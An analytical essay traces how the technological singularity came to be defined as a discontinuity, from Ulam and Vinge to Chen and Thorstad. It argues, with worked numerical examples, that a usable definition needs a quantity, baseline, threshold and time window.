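# Defining the technological singularity as a discontinuity

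## The singularity and how discontinuity entered its definition

The technological singularity is a supposed future event or period in which technology, usually through greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human affairs beyond recognition. The idea took roughly its present form between the 1950s and the 1990s, and mathematicians, science-fiction writers, economists and philosophers have all contributed to it. They disagree about what would cause the transformation, how long it would take and whether it will happen, but most of their accounts include a discontinuity, a break between history before the singularity and history after it. Very few of these writers state what would have to be measured to tell that such a break had occurred.

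The omission became awkward in 2026, when well-known people announced that the singularity had started. Kahn (2026) collected the announcements in *Welcome to the singularity*, written for Fortune magazine. Elon Musk said so in January, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that it had started on January 1. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the world was in "the foothills". Kahn thinks that whether the world is in the singularity "may be a matter of interpretation", but it need not remain one if someone can say what kind of break the word stands for and how to detect it.

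### From an obituary to a bestseller

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in any familiar form. Ulam's account is one sentence long. He gives no date for the conversation and no cause for the singularity, and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before this sentence, he reports another remark of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. The singularity sentence may therefore be as much about what people will care about as about what their inventions will do. Still, it contains both of the ideas that later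 writers joined, accelerating progress and a point past which things cannot continue as before.

A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The outcome would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify its speed. Thirty years could pass between generations, although the word "explosion" suggests a faster process.

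The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined these ideas into a single event, the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both Ulam's sentence and Good's argument, and lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge reasoned that once such minds drive progress, it will be much faster and will include the making of still better minds. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and Vinge expected superhuman minds to open a similarly large gap. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ...", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge considered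 superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress.

Vinge also listed signs to watch for, which most successors did not. If no singularity was coming, the performance of computer hardware would begin to level off early in the 2000s. If one was coming, machines would take over higher and higher grades of work, and radical ideas would spread faster. Vinge had the impression that such ideas once took decades to enter the culture and by 1993 took about eighteen months, but conceded that this might be the effect of an ageing imagination. These signs concerned only whether a singularity was approaching, and Vinge acknowledged having only analogies to describe its arrival.

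The book that made the idea famous treated the break differently, as relative to the observer. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, described the singularity as a "future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected the growth of technology to look vertical on a graph before the middle of this century. The growth rates would still be finite, but the changes would "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people with unenhanced biological brains. An enhanced person living through the same years might notice no rupture. Kurzweil's text in the next part of the chapter is about a smooth curve, but its epigraph, by the futurist Michael Anissimov, predicts a fundamental "discontinuity" as soon as the first transhuman intelligence begins to improve itself.

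The curve is exponential, which means the quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period of time. A convenient measure of such growth is the doubling time, which stays constant. With a starting value *x*₀ and a doubling time *T*, the value after *t* years is *x*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). A quantity that grows by about 3.5 percent a year doubles every 20 years, and one that grows by 100 percent a year doubles every year. Kurzweil's illustration is a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees them covering less than 1 percent of the water, leaves for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiply the pads by 128.

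The owner was shocked, but the lily pads had been growing in the same way all along. Similarly, an exponential curve has no "knee", Kurzweil's name for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and which technology was supposedly just reaching in 2005. If a quantity doubles every 20 years, every hundred-year stretch of its growth looks the same when plotted with the vertical axis scaled to the highest value. The apparent bend is always in the same place on the plot because it comes from the choice of axes.

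Kurzweil also made a stronger claim, that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising, so that doubling times shrink. The word "acceleration" is clearer if reserved for this kind of rise in the growth rate of a stated quantity. Plain exponential growth then involves no acceleration, however dramatic it looks. Even acceleration in this sense need not produce a break, because the formula reaches infinity at a finite date only under hyperbolic growth, a particularly steep kind.

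### Nine meanings

When Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the term had acquired what Sandberg called "an unfortunately large number of meanings". Sandberg counted nine and found that many writers, including Vinge, mix them. The right-hand column of the table below, which is not Sandberg's, marks a meaning as a break if the time after the singularity differs from the time before in something other than the speed of change.

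| Meaning | What happens | Break or fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Fast growth |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Fast growth |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Fast growth, with a break only if the loop starts abruptly |
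| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Break: a new kind of agent exists |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Break in foresight |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Break in organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, and ends in a crisis | Break: different dynamics apply afterwards |
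| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow | Neither: a turning point on a smooth curve |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time | Break in the mathematical sense |

Sandberg thought that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, and complained that the word "singularity" leads critics to wrongly assume this meaning and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Some critics, Sandberg noted, would rather drop the term. Most of the debate concerns three groups of meanings: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Accelerating change involves no break, whereas a prediction horizon is itself a break, so two people can both expect "the singularity" without expecting any of the same things. They may also differ over whether it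 happens to one machine, a small group, or the whole economy, and over whether it runs on the timescale of computers or of history.

One of Sandberg's models shows how machines could overtake people, a momentous change, without any acceleration in their progress. Suppose human intelligence stays at a constant level *X* while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. Machines overtake people at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b* and keep improving at the same rate as before. People would probably still experience a leap, because they are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own. Building on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sandberg represents the machines' apparent intelligence by an exponential, *e*^(*a*+*bt*), which seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot up through the human range.

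### Acceleration and discontinuity as a pair

The philosophers Amnon Eden, Eric Steinhart, David Pearce and James Moor made the most explicit attempt to build a definition from the two notions in their introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume they edited of essays for and against the idea. They wrote that before scientists could accept any version of the idea, someone had to restate it as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", one that evidence could in principle refute. With this in mind, they had sent their contributors fifteen questions, including what exactly the hypothesis claims, what could corroborate or refute it, and which metrics, if any, support the belief that progress is accelerating.

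They define a singularity hypothesis by acceleration and discontinuity, which they treat as jointly necessary and sufficient. The definition classifies texts, so an editor can use it to sort submissions. It sets no threshold for either condition, so a historian in 2060 could not use it to decide whether a singularity took place in the 2030s. Even for texts it gives odd results. An essay on Sandberg's straight-line overtaking would seem not to qualify, since nothing in that model accelerates.

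Eden and colleagues also describe acceleration more precisely than discontinuity. For acceleration, they list quantities that various authors have used: computations per second per dollar, measures of economic growth, total output of goods and services, and energy flow. For discontinuity, they offer "a turning-point in human history" that may take a few hours or a period of years. The same gap appears in their summary of the usual case for a singularity, which they call the Argument from Acceleration. It has three premises: (1) technological progress has long been accelerating; (2) it will probably continue to do so for several decades; and (3) if it does, the achievements will be so great that they radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies. It concludes that such a transformation is likely. Critics such as Theodore Modis dispute the second premise because, they argue, growth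 that looks like acceleration always levels off eventually. The problem for the definition is in the third premise, which doesn't indicate how much more progress would be enough for a radical transformation.

Eden and colleagues offer a metaphor, the black hole, instead of a measure. They hold that the word "singularity" owes more to astrophysics than to mathematics. At the theoretical centre of a black hole, quantities such as density become infinite or, more accurately, meaningless. They suggest that a superintelligent mind might likewise exceed the range of IQ tests by so much that an IQ score for it would be meaningless. An event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light escapes from inside it, so nobody outside can observe what happens there. Similarly, people now living might be unable to predict or understand events beyond a singularity. The first comparison concerns the failure of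 a measuring instrument, which a better instrument might fix, whereas the second concerns the limits of human foresight.

One of the fifteen questions is whether a singularity is a discontinuity, like a phase transition, or a process, like a "wave". A phase transition is an abrupt change of state. When water is heated at sea level, its density barely changes until 100 °C, where it boils and the density falls more than a thousandfold. A physicist can state which quantity changes, at what temperature and by how much. "Wave" is the futurist Alvin Toffler's word for a change that spreads through society over decades, such as the move from factories to knowledge as the main source of wealth. Eden and colleagues put the question to their contributors, but their own definition allows both answers. A change over a few decades takes tens of thousands of times longer than one over a few hours, and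 a term that covers both excludes so little that most of the twentieth century might qualify as a discontinuity.

Four years later, in *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) summed up the singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, and explained that the earlier version had left out superintelligence only because it was taken as implied. Adding it excludes purely economic or social upheavals, such as Toffler's, and brings the definition into line with Vinge's. It also means that von Neumann's remark, which Eden cites as the canonical statement of the discontinuity, meets only two of the three conditions, because the remark, at least as Ulam reported it, contains no superintelligence. Eden still explained discontinuity by the event horizon and gave no threshold for it.

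Without that threshold, people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a discontinuity has occurred. Eden discusses one critic, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who tracks the energy that flows through a system relative to its mass, across galaxies, living things, societies and machines. This quantity has risen faster and faster. Chaisson accepts the acceleration and even expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to call its arrival more important than earlier steps up in complexity. He compares it with the history of the universe, while believers in the singularity compare it with a few centuries of human history.

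### What a usable definition has to fix

To prevent disagreements of this kind, a definition has to be operational, meaning that different observers who apply it to the same facts reach the same verdict. An operational definition of a discontinuity has to specify a quantity to measure and a baseline to compare it with. The baseline represents what observers had reason to expect, and is usually the earlier trend extended forward. The definition also needs a threshold, the size of departure from the baseline that counts as a break, and a time window within which the departure has to happen or for which it has to last.

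The announcements of 2026 show that an informed observer can discuss a singularity without making all four. Stripe (2026) conceded to its investors that singularity is "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term". In a longer extract from the letter, quoted in the newsletter post *the silicon god delusion*, the Collisons explain that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", for example in the rate at which people start new firms, and decided to take "the phase change" seriously. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through Atlas, its service for forming companies, had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump in its history.

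The Collisons give a quantity and a date, and their phrase "long-run trends" implies a baseline. They do not say how large an inflection has to be, or how long it has to last, before it marks a singularity. They use "inflection" to mean an upward turn, whereas the inflexion point in Sandberg's list is where growth starts to slow. Their quantity is also a doubtful proxy for human history, since a payments company can gain customers from its rivals. Kahn reports a broader measure, a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data, in which a jump appears only among one-person firms. Their number has risen 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger companies has stayed roughly flat.

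In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, declared that the singularity had begun (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He defined it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, but he gave no threshold for how hard. There is evidence of this difficulty in mathematics. After OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model in October, some mathematicians told Kahn's readers to expect months, perhaps years, of work just to understand the proofs. But people have struggled to keep up for a long time. Ulam mentions that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no one could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. If difficulty keeping up were enough, the singularity was under way in the 1950s. Clark surely means something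 much stronger, but he would need a threshold to say how much stronger.

The American historian Henry Adams was one of the earliest writers on the singularity and among the more exact. In 1904, as Eden and colleagues recount, he proposed measuring technological progress by the amount of coal that society burns. He later devised a formula for the length of each phase of history and used it to argue that the singularity would come by about 2025. Coal now looks like a poor measure, but Adams made claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

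An invented series of numbers helps show what each of the four decisions does. Suppose an index of technology stands at 100 in year 0 and doubles every 20 years until year 100. It then doubles every year until year 105 and stays flat afterward.

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 25,600 | 51,200 | 102,400 | 102,400 |

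The index doubles five times in the first hundred years, to 3,200, and five more times in the next five years, to 102,400. Most people looking at a graph of it would say something happened in year 100.

Suppose we define a discontinuity as a fall in the average doubling time to a tenth or less of its earlier value. Over the five years after year 100, the average doubling time is 1 year, a twentieth of the earlier 20 years, so there is a discontinuity. Over the twenty years after year 100, the index doubles only five times, so the average doubling time is 4 years. That is a fifth of the earlier value, which doesn't meet the threshold. The quantity, baseline and threshold are the same in both cases, so the choice of window alone changes the result. With a threshold of a quarter instead of a tenth, both windows would give a discontinuity.

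## What is vague in the word discontinuity

Most definitions of the singularity use the word "discontinuity" without giving any numbers, and critics who call the word vague usually have several complaints. It has more than one sense, it has no sharp boundary, whether it applies depends on the time scale, and it has no unit of measurement. Each problem needs a separate fix, so a definition can solve one and still have the others.

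### Four separate faults

The word "discontinuity" is ambiguous because it can refer to different kinds of change. Eden, for example, writes that superintelligence marks "a discontinuity in our ontological and epistemological account of our existence". Ontology is about what exists and epistemology is about what people can know, so the phrase covers both the arrival of a new kind of mind and a loss of foresight. Either can happen without the other. A superintelligent machine that only proved theorems on request would be a new kind of mind, but the future might stay about as predictable as before. A world war makes the future unpredictable without introducing a new kind of mind.

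The word "singularity" is just as vague. Eden found that writers use it both for machines that might end human existence and for technology that frees people from disease and ageing. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, notes that Singularity University uses it for the disruption of a single industry, as when digital photography replaced film. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, takes the term to mean that AI becomes uncontrollable, which could happen with a machine no smarter than a person. Writers can avoid the ambiguity by choosing one sense and stating it.

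A term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The best-known example is from Brad Templeton's *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). Creatures without language could never have understood poetry, so the origin of language was a singularity in Vinge's sense. But nobody could identify the second when language capable of Shakespeare arose, even with a complete recording of every early human conversation. Templeton concluded that such a singularity involves no discontinuity, because "the path is continuous".

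A break can be real without having an exact beginning, just as some men are bald although nobody can name the hair whose loss made them so. The gradual path shows only that the break has blurred edges, and how much the blur matters depends on the speed of the change. In the comments below Templeton's post, Brian Atkins imagined people looking back on a "period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". If a takeoff were that fast, its beginning would be uncertain by a few hours, whereas the beginning of language may be uncertain by many thousands of years. A stipulated threshold would settle either date, but it would be somewhat arbitrary.

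The same event can look like a break or a slope depending on the time scale. On a chart 30 centimetres wide that covers the roughly 300,000 years of our species, a century takes up a tenth of a millimetre, and the Industrial Revolution looks like a vertical line. On a chart of the same width that covers only 1750 to 1850, each year takes up 3 millimetres and the line climbs gently. The frequency of measurement has a similar effect. Someone who reads the test series once every 25 years finds 3,200 in year 100 and 102,400 in year 125, a jump by a factor of 32. Someone who reads it every five months finds sixty rises of about 6 percent over the same period.

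In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly concludes more radically that people inside a transition cannot perceive it and see the break only in retrospect. He says that no caveman could have excitedly announced around the fire that they were now talking. Kelly also calls the singularity a mirage that moves with the observer, because an exponential curve has no knee. This is right about growth with a constant doubling time, but it doesn't apply to the test series, whose doubling time falls from 20 years to 1 however one draws the chart.

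The lack of a unit makes breaks hard to compare. Wood calls the coming discontinuity "unprecedented", which implies that it will be larger than those brought by farming, writing or the printing press. It is unclear in what respect it would be larger, and no one has proposed a unit for measuring turning points in history. Templeton believes that a few singularities have already happened, but without a unit, he and Wood cannot tell whether the next one will be larger.

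### What a window of hours to decades leaves out

The time scale causes the most trouble in definitions with a window as wide as the one Eden and his colleagues allow. Electric light, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane came into use within about forty years. Two world wars and the atomic bomb occurred within thirty-one years, and the internet and the mobile phone spread around the world in about thirty. Each of these could count as a turning point that took decades. The definition rules out only periods in which nothing important changed during a working life, and there have been few of those since 1800.

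A window this wide also makes a forecast very hard to refute. If a forecaster predicts a singularity in 2045 and it must happen within hours, everyone will know by the start of 2046 whether the forecast failed. If it may take thirty years, the forecaster can claim until 2075 that the wave is under way. The two versions also call for different preparations, since a parliament can pass laws during a wave but would barely have time to meet during a takeoff.

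In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers avoids some of this vagueness by including a time limit in his argument. He expects superintelligence "soon after" machines surpass the most intelligent human, and he defines "soon after" as within decades, though he notes that some people would say days. The limit is loose, but readers can tell what evidence would count against his claim.

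### A trilemma, and a proposal to drop the concept

Chen (2023), in *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian*, argues that the concept isn't worth repairing. A singularitarian, in Chen's usage, believes that a technological singularity will probably happen soon, and that people should act now so that it benefits humanity or at least does no harm. Both beliefs rely on the concept of a singularity, and Chen sees only three ways to understand it:

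1. The concept is literal. Then it is an artefact of mathematics, which appears in theories but probably never in nature.
2. The concept is metaphorical. Then the data fail to single out the singularity hypothesis, because they fit a rival hypothesis equally well.
3. The concept is nonsensical. Then the singularitarian's beliefs are meaningless.

Since all three are unwelcome, Chen recommends eliminating the concept.

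Chen explains the literal reading with the example of water circling a drain. A simple formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, and Chen expects that real intelligence won't become infinite either, even if a formula predicts it. Some people would reserve the word "singularity" for these infinities. In Gizmodo's debate *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, a participant called Mez insisted that the word means dividing by zero and that anyone who isn't talking about infinity should stop using it.

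Chen is right about the infinities, but a formula often breaks down where something real happens. A formula for the flow of a strong whirlpool, for example, breaks down at the centre, where the water gives way to a funnel of air. Sandberg makes a similar point about growth models, which may describe growth well for a time even if they predict infinity later and other factors intervene first. Chen also concedes that Ulam wrote only of the "appearance" of a singularity and that Kurzweil expected growth to stay finite. Chen's argument requires only that some singularitarians confuse the literal sense with their own, so it doesn't apply to writers who keep the two separate.

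Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopts a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He grants that the laws of physics impose limits but thinks machines might still far surpass people in a relatively short time. Chen calls this reading quasi-literal and replies that if Chalmers means infinity, he must admit that nobody will ever observe it, and if he doesn't, he is using a metaphor and faces the objections to metaphors.

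This reply depends on two meanings of "literal". A word may be literal because it keeps its mathematical meaning, or because a speaker can state its meaning without a figure of speech. Physicists borrowed "current" from rivers, but "electric current" is no longer a metaphor because they define it as the charge that passes a point per second. Chalmers does the same for "singularity" by defining the stages of the explosion. He writes AI+ for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. This may be impossible to measure, but it is a stated meaning, and nothing on Chen's list covers it.

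Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence. This definition doesn't require a discontinuity, because a rapid increase can be smooth.

Chen objects to the evidence for the metaphorical reading. Singularitarians point to exponential trends in computing, but the same data fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and slows as it approaches a ceiling. The mathematics supports Chen. The S-curve falls below the original exponential by a fraction equal to its current height divided by the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 1 percent, which is easily lost in measurement error, and the S-curve doesn't fall to half the exponential until it reaches half the ceiling. Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is.

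But this leaves open a question about the future, which means that the question is meaningful. Astronomers don't yet know whether there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, but that is no reason to abandon the concept of life. The S-curve also contradicts the singularity only if a singularity requires endless growth. Chen regards logistic growth as a law of nature that applies to technology too, but this law doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. Machine intelligence might level off slightly above the human level or a million times higher. The test series also levels off, after rising by a factor of 32 in five years.

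Chen continues that if the concept is nonsense, nobody can ever show the singularitarian's beliefs to be false, so they are unscientific by Karl Popper's criterion. But that criterion separates science from other kinds of meaningful talk, so a belief can fail it and still be meaningful. Chen also gives reasons for thinking the metaphorical hypothesis is probably false, and a reader who accepts them can hardly call it nonsense, because nonsense is neither true nor false. Many statements about the singularity are indeed impossible to refute, but this is because they specify no threshold.

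Chen's advice about vocabulary still stands. The economist Robin Hanson had widened "singularity" to cover any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Chen compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he likes in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, and asks why Hanson doesn't just write "an overwhelming departure". Others had already wanted to retire the word. Tim Tyler complained in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that what it refers to "doesn't look very singular", and in *Against The Singularity* that it has several contradictory meanings.

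People would lose little by following this advice, since, as Chen notes, they could still expect machines with superhuman intelligence and prepare for them. But it would not make their claims much more precise. Someone who writes "an overwhelming departure from earlier trends" still has to say which trends, over how many years, and how large a departure is overwhelming.

### Loose words and exact replacements

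The best defence of the concept is that vague concepts can still be useful. Historians can't name the day the Industrial Revolution began, and they disagree by decades about when it ended. They still use the term to ask why it started in Britain, or what it did to wages. Nobody in 1700 lived in a society of steam-powered factories, and by 1900 hundreds of millions of people did. The years in between include borderline cases, but these undermine very few of the questions historians want to ask.

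Historians of the Industrial Revolution can agree that Manchester in 1840 is an example of what they mean, even before they settle on a definition. There is no agreed example of the technological singularity, so readers of a forecast have to rely on the definition to know what is being predicted. Vagueness is therefore a more serious problem in a forecast than in a history book.

A loose concept can also be the starting point for an exact one. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure for this, which he called explication. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* explains, one first clarifies the loose concept informally, with examples, counterexamples and synonyms, and then proposes an exact concept to replace it. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws) and, if possible, simple. It can't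 be correct or incorrect, because the old concept was too loose to judge it against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept relevant, and the other three requirements make the replacement worthwhile.

Astronomers did this with the word "planet". They had found several objects that resembled the nine known planets and had no binding rule for whether to call them planets too. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto lost its status, but the other eight planets kept theirs, so the new rule preserved most of what people had meant before.

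Carnap's contemporary Peter Strawson objected that answering a question about an everyday concept by laying down rules for a scientific one changes the subject. He added that one can show the new concept's worth only by relating it to the old one. That takes a fairly exact grasp of the old concept, and someone who has that may not need a replacement. Pinder argues in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) that commentators usually reduce this critique to the slogan about changing the subject, and that the full version withstands their replies.

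Whether a definition of the singularity changes the subject depends on who is asking. Suppose an economist defines it as the first year in which world output doubles. That definition is useful to an investor who wants to know when past growth will stop being a guide. It doesn't help a reader who wonders, like von Neumann, whether human affairs as we know them can continue, because output might double while families, courts and religions carry on much as before, or a catastrophe might end human affairs without an economic boom.

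In W. V. Quine's more accommodating version of explication, people ask which purposes a troublesome expression served, then find other expressions that serve them with less trouble. "Discontinuity" has served at least two purposes in this debate. Forecasters use it to warn that old trends will mislead, and philosophers use it to say that people will no longer be the most capable minds. One exact concept is unlikely to do both, so explication would probably need a separate concept for each. The debate also has no undisputed cases like the eight planets. A proposed definition can at best stay close to what people say about earlier upheavals, such as the origin of language or the Industrial Revolution. If it counts neither of these as a discontinuity, or counts the arrival of the smartphone as one, it probably no longer captures what people in the debate mean by the word.

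### Orders of magnitude of intelligence

The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic, offers a fairly exact replacement for "discontinuity" in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He builds on the definition by Eden and his colleagues, and requires a singularity hypothesis to specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. His quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. The discontinuity comes when machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Thorstad finds that most advocates envision several orders, and quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at two to three.

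Given a quantity and a threshold, one can calculate how long growth at a given rate would take to reach the threshold. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would need almost 350 years to rise by three orders of magnitude. If it doubled every two years, it would need about 20. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 2 to 3, but not in relative terms.

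But the arithmetic works only if intelligence has a ratio scale, one with a true zero and equal units, on which one value can be ten times another, as with mass. IQ isn't a ratio scale. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15, so a score gives a person's position within a population. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average, which isn't a meaningful position in a population of eight billion.

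Without a ratio scale, "orders of magnitude" depends on an arbitrary choice of scores. Suppose one researcher gives the average person a score of 100 and a machine a score of 100,000, while another uses the logarithms of these scores, 2 and 5. Both rank every system in the same order. If the tests support only a ranking, neither researcher is wrong, and the machine is either a thousand times or two and a half times as intelligent as the person, depending on whose scores are used. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse requires a little less, because it compares gaps rather than ratios, but it still requires a unit for the gaps. He acknowledges that his argument assumes a measure that gives every system a value.

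Thorstad accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but stops doing so when the numbers become very large. The best computer circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Thorstad asks defenders of the hypothesis to explain what that could mean.

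Thorstad believes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The evidence includes a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in several fields, including in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Until someone justifies one scale over the other, these ratings can't show that intelligence grows only linearly.

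Chess gives "three orders of magnitude" a definite meaning, a lead of 1,200 points. But such a narrow scale isn't enough, because chess programs far surpassed the best human players years ago and human affairs went on as before. In a footnote, Thorstad suggests a broader measure by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Efficiency can be compared as a ratio, so a machine that learns from one example what a person learns from a thousand is a thousand times as efficient on that task. An overall figure, however, depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted, so a machine might reach the threshold on one list and miss it on another. A percentage score on a fixed set of puzzles wouldn't work either. If people solve 80 percent of them, a perfect machine scores only 1.25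 times as high.

Even an agreed scale would leave Thorstad's formulation incomplete, because intelligence is different from control over human destiny. People might keep an immensely intelligent machine confined. They might also lose control of their future long before any machine was ten times as intelligent as a person, by handing one decision after another to machines only slightly more capable than themselves.

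### A limit of about a decade

Wood instead limits how long the singularity lasts. He defines it as an unprecedented radical discontinuity in human history that is triggered by the emergence of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", lasts "at most, perhaps a decade" once it starts, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

The ten-year limit is an improvement. The philosopher Arne Naess called one expression more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. By this standard, "a discontinuity of at most ten years" is more precise than "a discontinuity", and it excludes Toffler's waves. Wood's condition on intelligence also avoids the problem of ratios because it needs only a ranking, although "comprehensively" leaves open how many tasks a machine may still fail. The other two parts help less. The first uses the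 word "discontinuity", which is what needs defining. The last adds a second sense of the word, the loss of foresight, which would exclude even a radical ten-year upheaval if experts had foreseen it in detail.

Wood doesn't explain why he chose ten years over five or twenty, but he expects that once superintelligent AI has emerged, it will probably be too late for people to react. This suggests a principled limit, the time institutions need to respond. Researchers could estimate that time from how long governments took to regulate earlier technologies.

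A time limit also needs a starting point, and Wood describes the emergence of superintelligent AI as one step in a longer sequence of changes. Suppose that the index in the test series measured machine intelligence on a ratio scale and that the average person scored 100. Machines would match the average person in year 0 and become a thousand times as intelligent shortly before year 105, which meets even a threshold of three orders of magnitude. The change exceeds Wood's limit if it is counted from year 0, because it takes more than a century, but falls well within the limit if it is counted from year 100, when growth speeds up, because it then takes five years. If the average person scored 3,200 instead, machines would reach the human level in year 100 and stop five years later at 32 times that level, which is within Wood's limit but short of even two orders of magnitude.

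## Discontinuity in the mathematical sense

Mathematicians had exact meanings for "singularity" and "discontinuity" long before futurists borrowed the words, so one way to remove the vagueness is to use the mathematical meanings. Chen dismissed this reading in the trilemma as an artefact of mathematics. It deserves more attention because it comes with a ready-made definition and because its most famous prediction was for November 2026.

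A quantity that changes over time can break in several ways, of which these matter most here:

| Break | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | *f*(*t*) = 1 before time 0, and 2 from then on | The value changes without passing through anything in between |
| Corner | *f*(*t*) = *t* before time 0, and 3*t* from then on | The value is unbroken, but the slope changes at once from 1 to 3 |
| Divergence | *f*(*t*) = 1/(*T* − *t*), for *t* before *T* | The value passes every limit as *t* approaches *T*, and the formula gives no value at *T* |

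A curve with a corner is continuous, and only its slope is discontinuous. A bank balance is itself discontinuous, because it jumps on payday. The height of a bouncing ball appears to have a corner each time the ball hits the floor. In slow motion the corner is a tight bend, because the ball takes a few thousandths of a second to flatten and spring back.

The word "singularity" suggests divergence. In mathematics it means a point where a function is undefined or badly behaved, and the physicist Richard Jones, in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, gives the example of 1/(*t* − *t*₀), which grows without limit as *t* approaches *t*₀. But some singularities involve no infinity. In *What is a singularity?*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2014) points out that "essential singularity", the phrase Ulam used, is a technical term, and gives the example of *e*^(−1/*x*) at *x* = 0.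 Suppose a quantity is 0 until time 0 and *e*^(−1/*t*) afterwards. At time 0 its value, its slope and every higher derivative are zero. Measurements up to that moment, however precise, would show a flat line and no sign that growth was about to start. Hossenfelder thinks von Neumann had this kind of failure of prediction in mind. She adds that none of the many definitions of the technological singularity has anything to do with an actual singularity in mathematics or physics.

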